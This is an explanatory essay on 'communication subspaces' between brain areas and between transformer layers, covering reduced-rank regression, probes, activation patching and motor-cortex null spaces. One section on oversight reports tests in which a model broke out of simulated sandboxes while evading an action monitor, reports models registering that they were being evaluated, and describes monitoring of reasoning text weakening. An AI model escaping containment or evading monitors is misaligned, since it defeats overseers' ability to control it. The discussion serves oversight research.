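# Do network layers communicate through narrow subspaces, and what would that mean for oversight?

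## What it means to send a signal through a subspace

A communication subspace is the set of activity patterns in one group of units that another group responds to. The units may be neurons in a brain area or numbers inside an artificial neural network. The sending group can produce many other patterns that have no effect on the receiving group. Neuroscientists introduced the term to describe recordings in which only a few of one brain area's activity patterns predicted activity in another. Researchers have described similar links in transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Talking Heads*, for example, describes how early layers of a model pass certain features to later layers through a handful of dimensions.

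The idea matters for AI safety because people who check models for dangerous behaviour have begun to read the models' internal signals, and sometimes to edit them. There is little point in editing a signal that no later part of the model uses, but reading it may still be useful, depending on the purpose.

### Vectors, maps and what a map discards

At any moment, each unit in a group has some level of activity. For a neuron, this might be the number of times it fired in the last tenth of a second; for an artificial unit, it is a number in memory. These levels, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Three units give a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and the same algebra works for several hundred units, though nobody can picture that space.

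A direction in this space is a pattern of change across units. For instance, the direction (1, −1, 0) means that the first unit goes up, the second goes down by the same amount, and the third stays the same. A subspace is a flat set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the nearest point in the subspace. This splits the vector into a part that lies in the subspace and a remainder at right angles to the subspace.

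A linear map turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. Suppose a sender has three units, with activities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a receiver takes in only two numbers, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$. As a matrix, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The receiver gets (4, 2) whether the sender is in the state (3, 1, 2) or (4, 0, 2), so no later computation in the receiver can distinguish the two states. An experimenter with access to the sender can distinguish them by computing $x_1 - x_2$, which is 2 in the first state and 4 in the second.

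The rank of a map is the number of independent directions it passes on, here two. Its null space is the set of directions it sends to zero, here the line along (1, −1, 0). The channel from this sender to this receiver is the plane perpendicular to that line, which contains (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both of the states above project onto the same point in the channel, (2, 2, 2), with leftovers of (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0). Neuroscientists call the direction of these leftovers a private dimension, because the sender's activity can vary along it without changing the receiver's activity. It is private only with respect to this receiver, and a receiver with different connections might respond only to activity along that direction.

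Rank is a crude count because it treats weak and strong signals alike. Gain measures how strongly the receiver responds to a unit change along a given direction. A change of length 1 moves the receiver's input by 1 along the third axis, by about 1.41 along (1, 1, 0), and by zero along (1, −1, 0). Cutting the weight on $x_3$ to a hundredth of its value leaves the rank at two, but the receiver then gets a nearly one-dimensional signal unless $x_3$ varies enormously. Researchers therefore often report an effective dimension, a graded count of the dimensions that carry most of the variance, which is smaller than the rank when a few dimensions dominate.

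Adding receiving units does not by itself widen a channel. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) illustrates this with three sending neurons and four receiving ones. If each receiver takes its own weighted sum of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$, the map still has rank two. Any rank-two map is equivalent to two steps: reducing the senders' activity to two numbers, then combining those numbers to produce each receiver's input. The senders can therefore move the receivers' activity only within a plane of its four-dimensional space.

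### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call communication between two groups narrow on the strength of quite different facts, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Sometimes they mean that the sender's own activity fills few dimensions. The usual tool is principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most and ranks them. Wu and Pillow note that in many large recordings, a few of these components capture a large fraction of the variability. But the components describe only the sender's activity, not its effect on the receiver. If $x_3$ never moves and $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change by equal and opposite amounts, the sender's activity runs along a single line. That line is the null space, so the receiver's input never changes, however much the sender's activity varies.

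What the receiver responds to depends on the wiring. In the three-unit example, the receiver responds to two of the three dimensions, and this holds for every state the sender could be in, including states it never enters. To establish this, an experimenter has to push the sender's activity along different directions and watch the receiver. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also work it out from the weights, at least for a single linear step.

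Neuroscientists usually have only statistical evidence, which shows that a few dimensions of the sender's activity are enough to predict the receiver's. This doesn't establish which dimensions affect the receiver. If $x_3$ hardly varied during the recording, a single dimension would predict nearly everything the receiver did, even though the receiver would have responded to a change in $x_3$. If $x_2$ stayed at zero throughout, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ were equal in every sample, so each predicts the receiver's first input perfectly, but the receiver doesn't respond to a change along (1, −1, 0). A third area that drives both groups can also make the sender's activity predict the receiver's when the two aren't connected. Wu and Pillow call their method fundamentally correlational. They add that signals between real brain areas usually travel in both directions, so the analyst chooses which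 area to label the "input region" and which the "output region".

A network can have many narrow links and still transmit many dimensions of activity in total. If the three-unit sender had a second receiver that read only $x_1 - x_2$, the two links would be narrow, with rank two and rank one, but together the receivers would read all of the sender's activity. Evidence about one sender and one receiver, or about one task, is therefore not enough to determine how much of a network's activity goes unread.

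### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's structure in the way most later work on channels does. At each token position, the model keeps a running activation vector called the residual stream. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and open. The vector starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. The model then applies a stack of layers, whose components read the stream, compute something and add the result back in.

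Most of these components are of two kinds. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with each earlier one, decides by a score how much weight to give each, and copies a transformed version of what it finds there into the current position's stream. It reads the stream through three separate linear maps to do this: the query and key maps produce the scores, and the value map picks out what to copy. A direction that the value map discards may therefore still affect where the head looks. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the standard formula,

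$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}} \cdot f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x),$$

in which $W_{\text{up}}$ reads from the stream, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $W_{\text{down}}$ writes back. Each neuron in the MLP takes in one number, the stream's value along one direction, and writes along one other direction.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction. Researchers can also apply the unembedding after an earlier layer to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there.

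By design, each component can read only a small part of the residual stream. A single MLP neuron reads one direction. An attention head reads more, but in the open model Pythia-6.9B, the residual stream has 32 times as many dimensions as the space inside one head, so each of the head's maps must discard nearly all directions. It is therefore no surprise that a head reads a small subspace. It would be more interesting if hundreds of heads and many thousands of neurons all read the same small subspace, or if one head passed a signal to another through far fewer dimensions than its size allows.

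The stream works by addition, and here the comparison with brains needs care. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches a given layer as an exact sum. With $s_i$ for the stream at position $i$ and $t_i$ for the token there,

$$s_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added and the sum runs over every component in every earlier layer. A reader in the twentieth layer does not get the output of the nineteenth. It gets everything since the beginning, added up.

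Suppose the two states from before, (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2), are stream vectors in a toy transformer with three dimensions. A second-layer component that reads only $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$ gets (4, 2) both times, so it must write the same output both times, say (0, 0, 5). Adding this to the stream gives (3, 1, 7) and (4, 0, 7). A third-layer component that reads $x_1 - x_2$ still gets 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. In a strict relay, where each stage passes on only its own output, the third stage would have received (0, 0, 5) both times, and the difference would have been permanently lost. Brains also have bypass routes, so no real area is a pure relay. But a recording from two areas covers only one link, and in a transformer one link is a very small part of what can happen to a signal.

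So information that one layer doesn't read stays in the sum, where later components can read it, unless some component cancels it by writing its opposite. Attention heads at later positions can also read it. Showing that a piece of information lies outside every channel therefore requires checking all the later readers, including the unembedding. Even then, the algebra of null spaces is only approximately right, because most transformers rescale the stream vector before each component reads it, so a large change along an unread direction slightly shrinks everything else.

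### Reading and changing the internal state

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It lists four things to examine: a model's actions, its messages to other AI systems, the reasoning text it writes while it works, and its internal activations. Communication channels between layers are relevant to the activations, which overseers read with probes and change with interventions.

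A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum, which measures the activation vector along one direction. The quantity $x_1 - x_2$ in the three-unit example is a linear probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the compute, because the monitored model had already produced the activations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Because the probes were not good enough to work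 alone, McKenzie and colleagues suggest using one as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

They read from layer 31 of 80, which they picked by cross-validation, based on how well a probe performed there on held-out examples. This is sensible for classifying conversations, but it does not test whether the model's later layers use the direction the probe found. A good probe score shows only that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

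Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations or weights during a run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines one common form, in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. In the three-unit example, adding (1, 1, 0) to the state (3, 1, 2) changes the receiver's input from (4, 2) to (6, 2). Adding (1, −1, 0) to the same state instead changes the probe's reading from 2 to 4 but leaves the receiver's input at (4, 2).

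Internal signals have become more important because other signals are getting less dependable. Monitoring of AI agents relies heavily on their reasoning text, or chain of thought. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Any steps GPT-6 Astra took to reach those answers took place in its activations.

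Monitoring actions also has limits. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can access) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got past both the sandbox and the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

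OpenAI expects the trend in reasoning text to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can make it easier for models to control what their written reasoning shows. They name activations as something else to monitor. But AISI concluded, after interviewing 25 experts, that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the weakening of existing ones, and that current models' internal representations may not stay readable.

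Channels raise two questions. The first is whether information that matters for safety could lie outside them. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a future model registered the same thing only in its activations, would the trace have to lie in directions that later layers read, or could it lie where nothing downstream responds to it? The second question is whether knowing the channels would improve probes and interventions. A probe confined to the directions that later layers read might mislead less often or keep working longer as the model changes, and an intervention aimed at those directions might change the target behaviour and little else.

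## How a channel between two brain areas is measured

Neuroscientists rarely know the wiring between two brain areas in enough detail to identify a channel from it, so they estimate the channel from simultaneous recordings of both areas. They usually use reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a limit on the rank of the fitted map. Wu and Pillow explain the steps in their tutorial.

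### Fitting a map of limited rank

The experimenter divides the recording into time bins and counts each neuron's spikes in each bin. Semedo and colleagues used bins of 100 milliseconds in their 2019 study of two visual areas, V1 and V2. Longer bins give steadier counts but blur fast changes. The counts go into two tables, $X$ for the sender and $Y$ for the receiver, with one row per time bin and one column per neuron. The analyst usually subtracts each neuron's average from its counts, and may shift one table in time to allow for the delay between the areas.

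The first step is ordinary least squares, which finds the weights that predict $Y$ from $X$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat{W}_{LS} = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

Each column of this matrix holds the weights for one receiving neuron. Nothing so far limits the matrix's rank, so with 111 sending neurons and 37 receiving ones, the rank will almost always be 37, because noise gives every receiving neuron slightly different weights.

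The second step is principal components analysis, run on the predictions $X\hat{W}_{LS}$ and not on either recording. The analyst computes the eigenvectors of

$$\hat{W}_{LS}^{\top}X^{\top}X\hat{W}_{LS}$$

and keeps the $r$ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $V$. These are the patterns across receiving neurons along which the predictions vary most.

The third step projects the weights onto those patterns:

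$$\hat{W}_{RRR} = \hat{W}_{LS}VV^{\top} = UV^{\top}, \qquad U = \hat{W}_{LS}V.$$

The result has rank $r$. The columns of $U$ are patterns across sending neurons that together span the estimated channel. Any change in the sender's activity at right angles to all of them does not change the prediction. Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, apply the same formula to simulated networks and call these columns "predictive dimensions", a more literal description of what the method finds.

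No other rank-$r$ matrix predicts the recorded data with a smaller squared error. Least squares leaves an error uncorrelated with the sender's activity, so the squared error of any other map is the fixed least-squares error plus the squared distance between that map's predictions and the least-squares predictions. Principal components analysis minimizes that distance by finding the rank-$r$ table closest to the least-squares predictions.

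### Two shortcuts that give different answers

It might seem simpler to find the sender's own principal components and predict the receiver from the top few, a method called principal component regression. Another option is to fit the least-squares matrix and keep only its strongest parts. The singular value decomposition does this by splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces and ordering them by gain. Either shortcut can pick the wrong directions, because a sender direction's contribution to the receiver depends on two things at once. In the simplest case, where the sender's principal components line up with the rank-one pieces of the map, direction $i$ contributes

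$$\sigma_i^2 s_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the sender's activity along it and $s_i$ is the gain.

In a simple example, two uncorrelated sending neurons push the receiver along separate directions, the first with gain 2 and the second with gain 1. The first neuron's variance is 1 and the second's is 9, as in one of Wu and Pillow's illustrations. The first neuron therefore contributes 2² × 1 = 4 units of variance to the receiver, and the second contributes 1² × 9 = 9. Reduced-rank regression limited to one dimension keeps the second neuron, while truncating the weight matrix keeps the first because its gain is higher. If the second neuron's variance drops to 2, the contributions become 4 and 2. Reduced-rank regression then switches to the first neuron, but principal component regression still keeps the second because it varies more.

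The gap can be large in real data. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language models' activation vectors for spoken words to predict brain activity in people listening to those words. One of their datasets has recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. On that dataset, reduced-rank regression needed an average of 20 dimensions to come within 1% of its best performance. Doing as well with the models' own principal components generally took hundreds of them.

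A third related method, canonical correlation analysis, finds pairs of directions, one in each area, whose activity is as correlated as possible. It ignores how much of the receiver's variance each pair explains, so it can find a pair that is nearly perfectly correlated but explains almost none of the receiver's activity.

### Choosing the rank

The analyst has to choose the rank $r$, and the published "dimension" of a channel is often just the $r$ they chose. The standard way to choose it is cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the map on nine, measures how well it predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Performance on the held-out data rises with rank at first, then falls as the extra dimensions start to fit noise in the training data.

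Choosing the rank where performance peaks can give an unstable answer, because the curve is often nearly flat there and a different split of the data may move the peak by several ranks. Semedo and colleagues used a more conservative rule and took the smallest rank whose performance lies within one standard error of the maximum. Suppose a channel explains 10%, 14%, 15.5%, 16% and 15.8% of the receiver's variance at ranks one to five, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The peak is at rank four, but the one-standard-error rule gives rank three because 15.5% is above the cutoff of 15%. This rule gives a more stable answer but discards weak dimensions that may be real.

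The rule can also find a channel where none exists. In *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026) simulated populations with no direct link between them, and the rule assigned a positive rank in 18% of cases. Adding a permutation test, which compares the fit with fits to shuffled data, lowered the false-positive rate to 4%.

The way the analyst fits the weights matters too. With noisy data or few samples, least squares tends to produce large, erratic weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which changes the first step to

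$$\hat{W}_{ridge} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is usually chosen by cross-validation. The other steps stay the same. Wu and Pillow tried the plain and ridge versions on one of Semedo and colleagues' sessions, predicting 37 V2 neurons from 111 V1 neurons at every rank from one to ten. The plain version did best at rank 4. The ridge version kept improving up to rank 7, and it predicted held-out data better than the plain version at every rank.

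The same neurons in the same session give a channel of four or seven dimensions, depending on the estimator. Seven is better supported because that estimator predicts better, but neither number measures the anatomy. Wu and Pillow attribute the difference to noise, which hid the additional dimensions from the plain method. A longer recording might reveal more. In general, a rank chosen by cross-validation is the number of dimensions the data can support, and it is lower when data are scarce.

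### Describing a fitted channel

The most common measure of a channel's effective dimension is the participation ratio. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of the channel's output $XW$, which measure the variance along each of its principal components, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

The ratio is $r$ when $r$ dimensions share the variance equally, so it is 1 when one dimension carries all of it. For eigenvalues of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is four, the squared sum is 144 and the sum of squares is 84, so the effective dimension is about 1.7. The three weaker dimensions together still carry a quarter of the variance, so a very low effective dimension in a paper doesn't mean the other dimensions are negligible.

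Researchers also apply this ratio to the activity of a single population, where it is sensitive to how much they recorded. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with $P$ stimuli, $Q$ recorded neurons and a true value of $\gamma$, the naive estimate follows

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{naive}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

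on average, provided that all three numbers are large and the activity is similar in size across stimuli and across neurons. A population with a true dimension of 100 would appear to have about 48 dimensions to an experimenter who recorded 100 of its neurons during 1,000 stimuli. Chun and colleagues derive a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias.

How wide a channel is and how much it explains are separate matters. For the second, Wu and Pillow define the communication fraction, the variance of the channel's output divided by the total variance of the receiver:

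$$CF = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(W^{\top}\Sigma_X W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_Y)}.$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the two areas, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances on a matrix's diagonal. On the data used for the fit, the fraction runs from 0, when the map predicts nothing, to 1, when it predicts the receiver perfectly. The number of dimensions doesn't determine the fraction, so a seven-dimensional channel may have a fraction of 0.05 or 0.5.

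Their input alignment index asks whether the channel uses the directions in which the sender is most active. It compares the variance that gets through with the most and the least that could get through if one rotated the same weights relative to the sender's activity:

$$\alpha_{in} = \frac{\alpha^{raw} - \alpha^{min}}{\alpha^{max} - \alpha^{min}}, \qquad \alpha^{raw} = \mathrm{Tr}(W^{\top}\Sigma_X W).$$

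To get the maximum, one pairs the highest gain with the sender's largest principal component, the next highest with the next largest, and so on:

$$\alpha^{max} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

with both the gains and the variances sorted from largest to smallest. For the minimum, one pairs the highest gain with the smallest component instead. An index near 1 means that the sender's dominant activity drives the prediction. An index near 0 means that the dominant activity is mostly private, and the channel uses quieter directions.

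The index can depend heavily on the chosen rank. In the earlier example, the two sending neurons have variances of 1 and 9 and gains of 2 and 1. If the analyst keeps both dimensions, the variance that gets through is 4 + 9 = 13. The best arrangement would give 4 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 37 and the worst gives 13, so the index is 0. If the analyst keeps only one dimension, reduced-rank regression retains the more variable neuron and drops the other. The variance that gets through is then 9, the most that a single dimension with gain 1 could pass on, so the index is 1. This two-neuron case is extreme, but it means that an alignment index is hard to interpret without the rank used to compute it.

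### What the analyst's choices leave out

Semedo and colleagues fitted a separate map for each visual stimulus, a grating at a particular angle. The channel can therefore differ between stimuli, and, as Wu and Pillow point out, the rank can be low for each stimulus but high overall. If eight gratings each used two dimensions and no two gratings shared any, every separate fit would find a two-dimensional channel, but the full set would need sixteen dimensions.

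They also subtracted each neuron's average response at each moment after the stimulus appeared. The fitted channel therefore describes shared fluctuations from one presentation to the next and leaves out the average response to the stimulus. Wu and Pillow think this is reasonable if stimulus information reaches the receiver by a route that bypasses the sender. If the information travels through the sender, the subtraction removes part of the signal the analyst wants to study. Subtracting the average and keeping it suit different questions, and Wu and Pillow do not regard either choice as the correct one.

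A single rank may also average over frequencies at which the channel has quite different numbers of dimensions. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* predicts that the V1–V2 channel has the fewest dimensions in the frequency band where the two areas' activity is most coherent, and that this band moves to higher frequencies as image contrast increases. Running the regression separately at each frequency would test this.

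The method also assumes that the receiver responds to the sender in a fixed, linear way. If the true relationship is curved, the fit returns the best linear approximation, which may be a poor one. Celotto and colleagues simulated a link whose strength and sign depended on a third variable, such as an animal's level of arousal. The positive and negative effects cancelled on average, so reduced-rank regression attributed none of the receiver's variance to that part of the sender, however strong the link. An analyst would have classed the direction as private even though the receiver was responding to it. Any claim that a receiver does not respond to part of the sender's activity is open to this kind of error.

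### Correlation and causation

The most serious objection is that the method does not measure communication, since signals running the other way, or a third area that drives both, can produce the same fit. Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading because it implies that someone has measured a signal passing from one area to the other.

For this reason, Celotto and colleagues have dropped the term and instead use "additive interaction subspaces". They note that swapping the sender and receiver in the regression does not establish the direction of communication either. In their simulations, the fitted channel had too many dimensions when a third variable influenced both populations and they did not remove its effect first. An analyst can remove the effect of such a variable only after measuring it, and no recording covers everything that might drive both areas.

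A low-dimensional subspace of one system's activity can predict activity in another even when nothing connects the two. Paris and Finn used regression to find such a subspace in a language model, and it predicted activity in a listener's brain. The two correlate because both respond to the same words. The same regression between two brain areas would have produced a result that looks like a channel.

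*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, which analyses the same 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons, puts local connections from V1 at about 95% of V2's inputs and concludes that other areas can't have a strong influence. If that figure is right, a third area is a less likely explanation. But the figure doesn't rule out signals from V2 back to V1, and it doesn't show that the recorded V1 neurons are responsible. They are a tiny sample, and some may merely fluctuate together with unrecorded neighbours that do project to V2.

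### The same measurement in an artificial network

Most of these difficulties arise because experimenters observe only a small part of a system whose wiring is unknown. In an artificial network, they can record every unit and run as many inputs as the computing budget allows. Recording every unit removes the term for unrecorded neurons from Chun and colleagues' formula, and with 100,000 inputs, a true dimension of 100 would be measured as 99.9. The direction of communication is also known, because signals in a transformer run from earlier layers to later ones, except for what passes through text that the model generates and then receives as input.

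Shared input is also a problem in transformers. Two components that read the same residual stream will often have correlated activity even if neither reads what the other wrote, so regression on their activations would be as ambiguous as it is in the brain. But the experimenter can also examine the model's weights. Wang uses them to score how strongly each writer is coupled to each later reader, without running any text through the model, and compares each score with the exact value expected by chance. The experimenter can then test a candidate channel by intervening. When Wang deleted a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in six models, they lost the ability to continue a sequence by copying from its earlier appearance in the text. This showed that the models depended on the subspace, which regression on recordings could not have shown.

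Even with full access to a network, some measurements are inexact. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the participation ratio in a transformer after averaging each token's state over a limited set of contexts. The noise left in those averages spreads over all dimensions and inflates the ratio, while a separate sampling error deflates it. The ratio also depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses, because a direction along which activity doesn't vary across those inputs adds nothing to it.

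## What recordings from brains show

The term "communication subspace" comes from a 2019 study in which Semedo and colleagues recorded simultaneously from two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V2. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and V2 depends on input from V1. The anaesthetised monkeys faced a screen showing moving gratings. Neurons respond a little differently each time the same grating appears, and the researchers relied on these fluctuations. According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), they wanted to know whether all of V1's fluctuations were related to activity in V2, or only some.

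### V1, V2 and a comparison within V1

Using reduced-rank regression, Semedo and colleagues found that only a low-dimensional subspace of V1 activity correlated with V2 activity. The estimated number of dimensions depends on the method, and Wu and Pillow got two different estimates for the same session.

Noisy neurons or a short recording could also produce a low number. Semedo and colleagues checked this by using the same method to predict a second group of V1 neurons from the first. They found no such restriction, so the method is unlikely to explain the result. But neighbouring neurons in one area share many unrecorded inputs, which can add dimensions to a prediction whether or not the two groups exchange signals. The prediction from V1 to V2 is therefore narrow relative to an imperfect measure of communication within V1.

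More surprisingly, V1's dominant patterns of activity were not the ones that best predicted V2 activity. Some of V1's largest fluctuations must therefore have had little effect on the recorded V2 neurons.

No particular subset of V1 neurons accounted for the result, which is evidence against the explanation that only a few of them project to V2. Byron Yu, who co-led the study, told the Simons Foundation that a communication subspace can exist whether or not every neuron projects to the other area, because it depends on how the connection weights are arranged. In the three-unit example, where the receiver takes in $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$, every sending unit has a connection, but $x_1 - x_2$ has no effect.

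Yu also suggested that an area representing both the colour and the movement of an object could send colour to one place and movement to another, if each receiver had its own subspace. Recordings from one sender and one receiver can't show whether this happens.

The narrow link seems to hold beyond V1 and V2. Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021), in *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, recorded neurons in two brain areas of two awake monkeys doing a visual task. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to visual motion, and the superior colliculus (SC) is a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Predicting SC from MT took 1.8 dimensions on average, and predicting MT from SC took 1.6. Predicting one half of the MT neurons from the other half took about 3.7, and the same test within SC took 4.

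These recordings also help address the worry that the receiver's activity might be so simple that predicting it could never require many dimensions. SC's shared fluctuations had about four dimensions, yet about two dimensions of MT activity predicted them as well as the full set did, though both predictions left most of the variation unexplained.

### Preparing a movement without making it

It is unclear whether the private activity in visual cortex does anything. The evidence for a function is stronger in motor cortex, where activity that doesn't drive the output at one moment appears to matter for what happens next.

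In some experiments, monkeys see a target and wait for a signal before reaching for it. During the wait, neurons in premotor and primary motor cortex change their firing depending on the direction of the coming reach. The arm stays still even though both areas project to the spinal cord. According to *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), the standard explanation had been that this activity is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to activate the muscles.

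Kaufman and colleagues (2014) proposed a different explanation, based on recordings from both areas while monkeys made straight and curved reaches. They estimated how cortical activity related to muscle activity and used this to divide the space of cortical activity into "output-potent" directions, which drive the muscles, and "output-null" directions, which don't. Preparatory activity lay mostly in the output-null directions.

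Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both neurons fire at 10 spikes per second at rest. During preparation for a reach to the left, the first neuron's rate rises to 15 and the second's falls to 5. For a reach to the right, the reverse happens. The sum is 20 in every case, so the muscle stays at rest, although anyone recording both neurons could tell which reach was coming. When both rates rise to 15, the sum becomes 30 and the muscle contracts.

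Output-null activity has no immediate effect on the muscle, but it can change the muscle's later input because the neurons also affect each other. For example, the two neurons' departures from rest might be (5, −5), which add up to zero. If the connections between the neurons preserve the first departure and reverse the sign of the second, the next state is (5, 5), and the muscle's input is 10. If the preparatory state had been (2, −2), the later input would have been 4. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this research, describes output-null factors as essential to the overall computation even though they do not directly drive movement.

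Evidence for this role comes from comparing different ways of starting a reach. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports that each reach direction had its own preparatory state, which was similar whether a cue started the reach, the monkey chose when to start, or the reach was almost automatic. In the near-automatic reaches, the preparatory activity came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement activity. Preparatory activity therefore appeared even when the monkey had no need to wait, and it was strongest just before reaches the monkey initiated itself. One would not expect either result if the activity served only to hold the movement back.

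Lebedev argues that this account appears to contradict some earlier results. He also points out that premotor and primary motor cortex project to each other as well as to the spinal cord. A direction that is null for the muscles may therefore be part of a channel between the two areas.

A stronger challenge comes from the eye-movement system. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied part of the monkey frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory activity built up there while the eyes were still, and changes in its strength predicted the movement that followed. Darlington and Lisberger take this as evidence against the null-space explanation for this area. They propose that the area's output sets how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. If eye speed is roughly this setting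 multiplied by the target's speed, raising the setting does not move the eyes while the target is still, because the target's speed is zero.

On this account, the preparatory signal reaches the circuit that controls the eyes and changes how it will respond, without yet causing any movement. An observer who saw no movement might wrongly conclude that the signal lay outside the channel. Both explanations predict that the muscles stay still during the wait, but they differ on whether anything downstream responds to the preparatory activity during that time. Each may be right about a different part of the motor system.

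Most of this work identifies the null directions statistically. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, for example, defines movement dimensions in each brain region as those whose activity best matches the activity of the motor and premotor nuclei that drive licking. Activity can resemble a motor command without causing it, so showing that a direction is null would require pushing cortical activity along it and finding that the muscles don't respond.

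### Attention and feedback

Even if a channel depended only on fixed wiring, a brain could change how much passes through it by changing the sender's activity. Adam Kohn, another leader of the 2019 study, suggested to the Simons Foundation that an area could strengthen its influence on another by producing more of the patterns that lie in the shared subspace, presumably faster than it could alter its synapses. Alternatively, the mapping between the areas could itself change.

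Srinath and colleagues looked for such changes while monkeys shifted their attention. A cue told the animals which of two moving patterns was more likely to change direction. The monkeys detected 76.5% of medium-difficulty changes at the cued location and 51.8% at the other. When the monkeys attended to the location that the recorded neurons responded to, MT and SC activity predicted each other better, but predictions within each area did not improve reliably. The number of dimensions between the areas hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.8 for MT to SC.

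The paper's title goes further than this evidence. Two channels can have the same number of dimensions but point in different directions, like two different planes in ordinary space. To test for this, the researchers fitted a map in one attention condition and used it to predict activity in the other. Maps within an area worked almost as well after the swap, but maps between areas lost accuracy. The researchers caution that this shows only that linear methods could not find a subspace common to both conditions, not necessarily that the geometry changed. Attention therefore left the number of dimensions about the same, but it is still unclear whether it changed the channel's directions.

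Attention also improved predictions from V1 to MT in a second set of recordings, which had several dozen V1 neurons and one MT neuron at a time. This supports the claim that attention strengthens the statistical link between brain areas. These recordings can't show how many dimensions the link uses, because a linear map to a single neuron has rank one at most.

Signals also travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2021) asked whether signals in the two directions use the same activity patterns. They compared V1 activity with V2 activity a few milliseconds earlier or later, using canonical correlation analysis, which treats both areas alike. They used only the most correlated pair of patterns, one from each area, because the second pair's correlation was on average 60% lower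 and close to chance.

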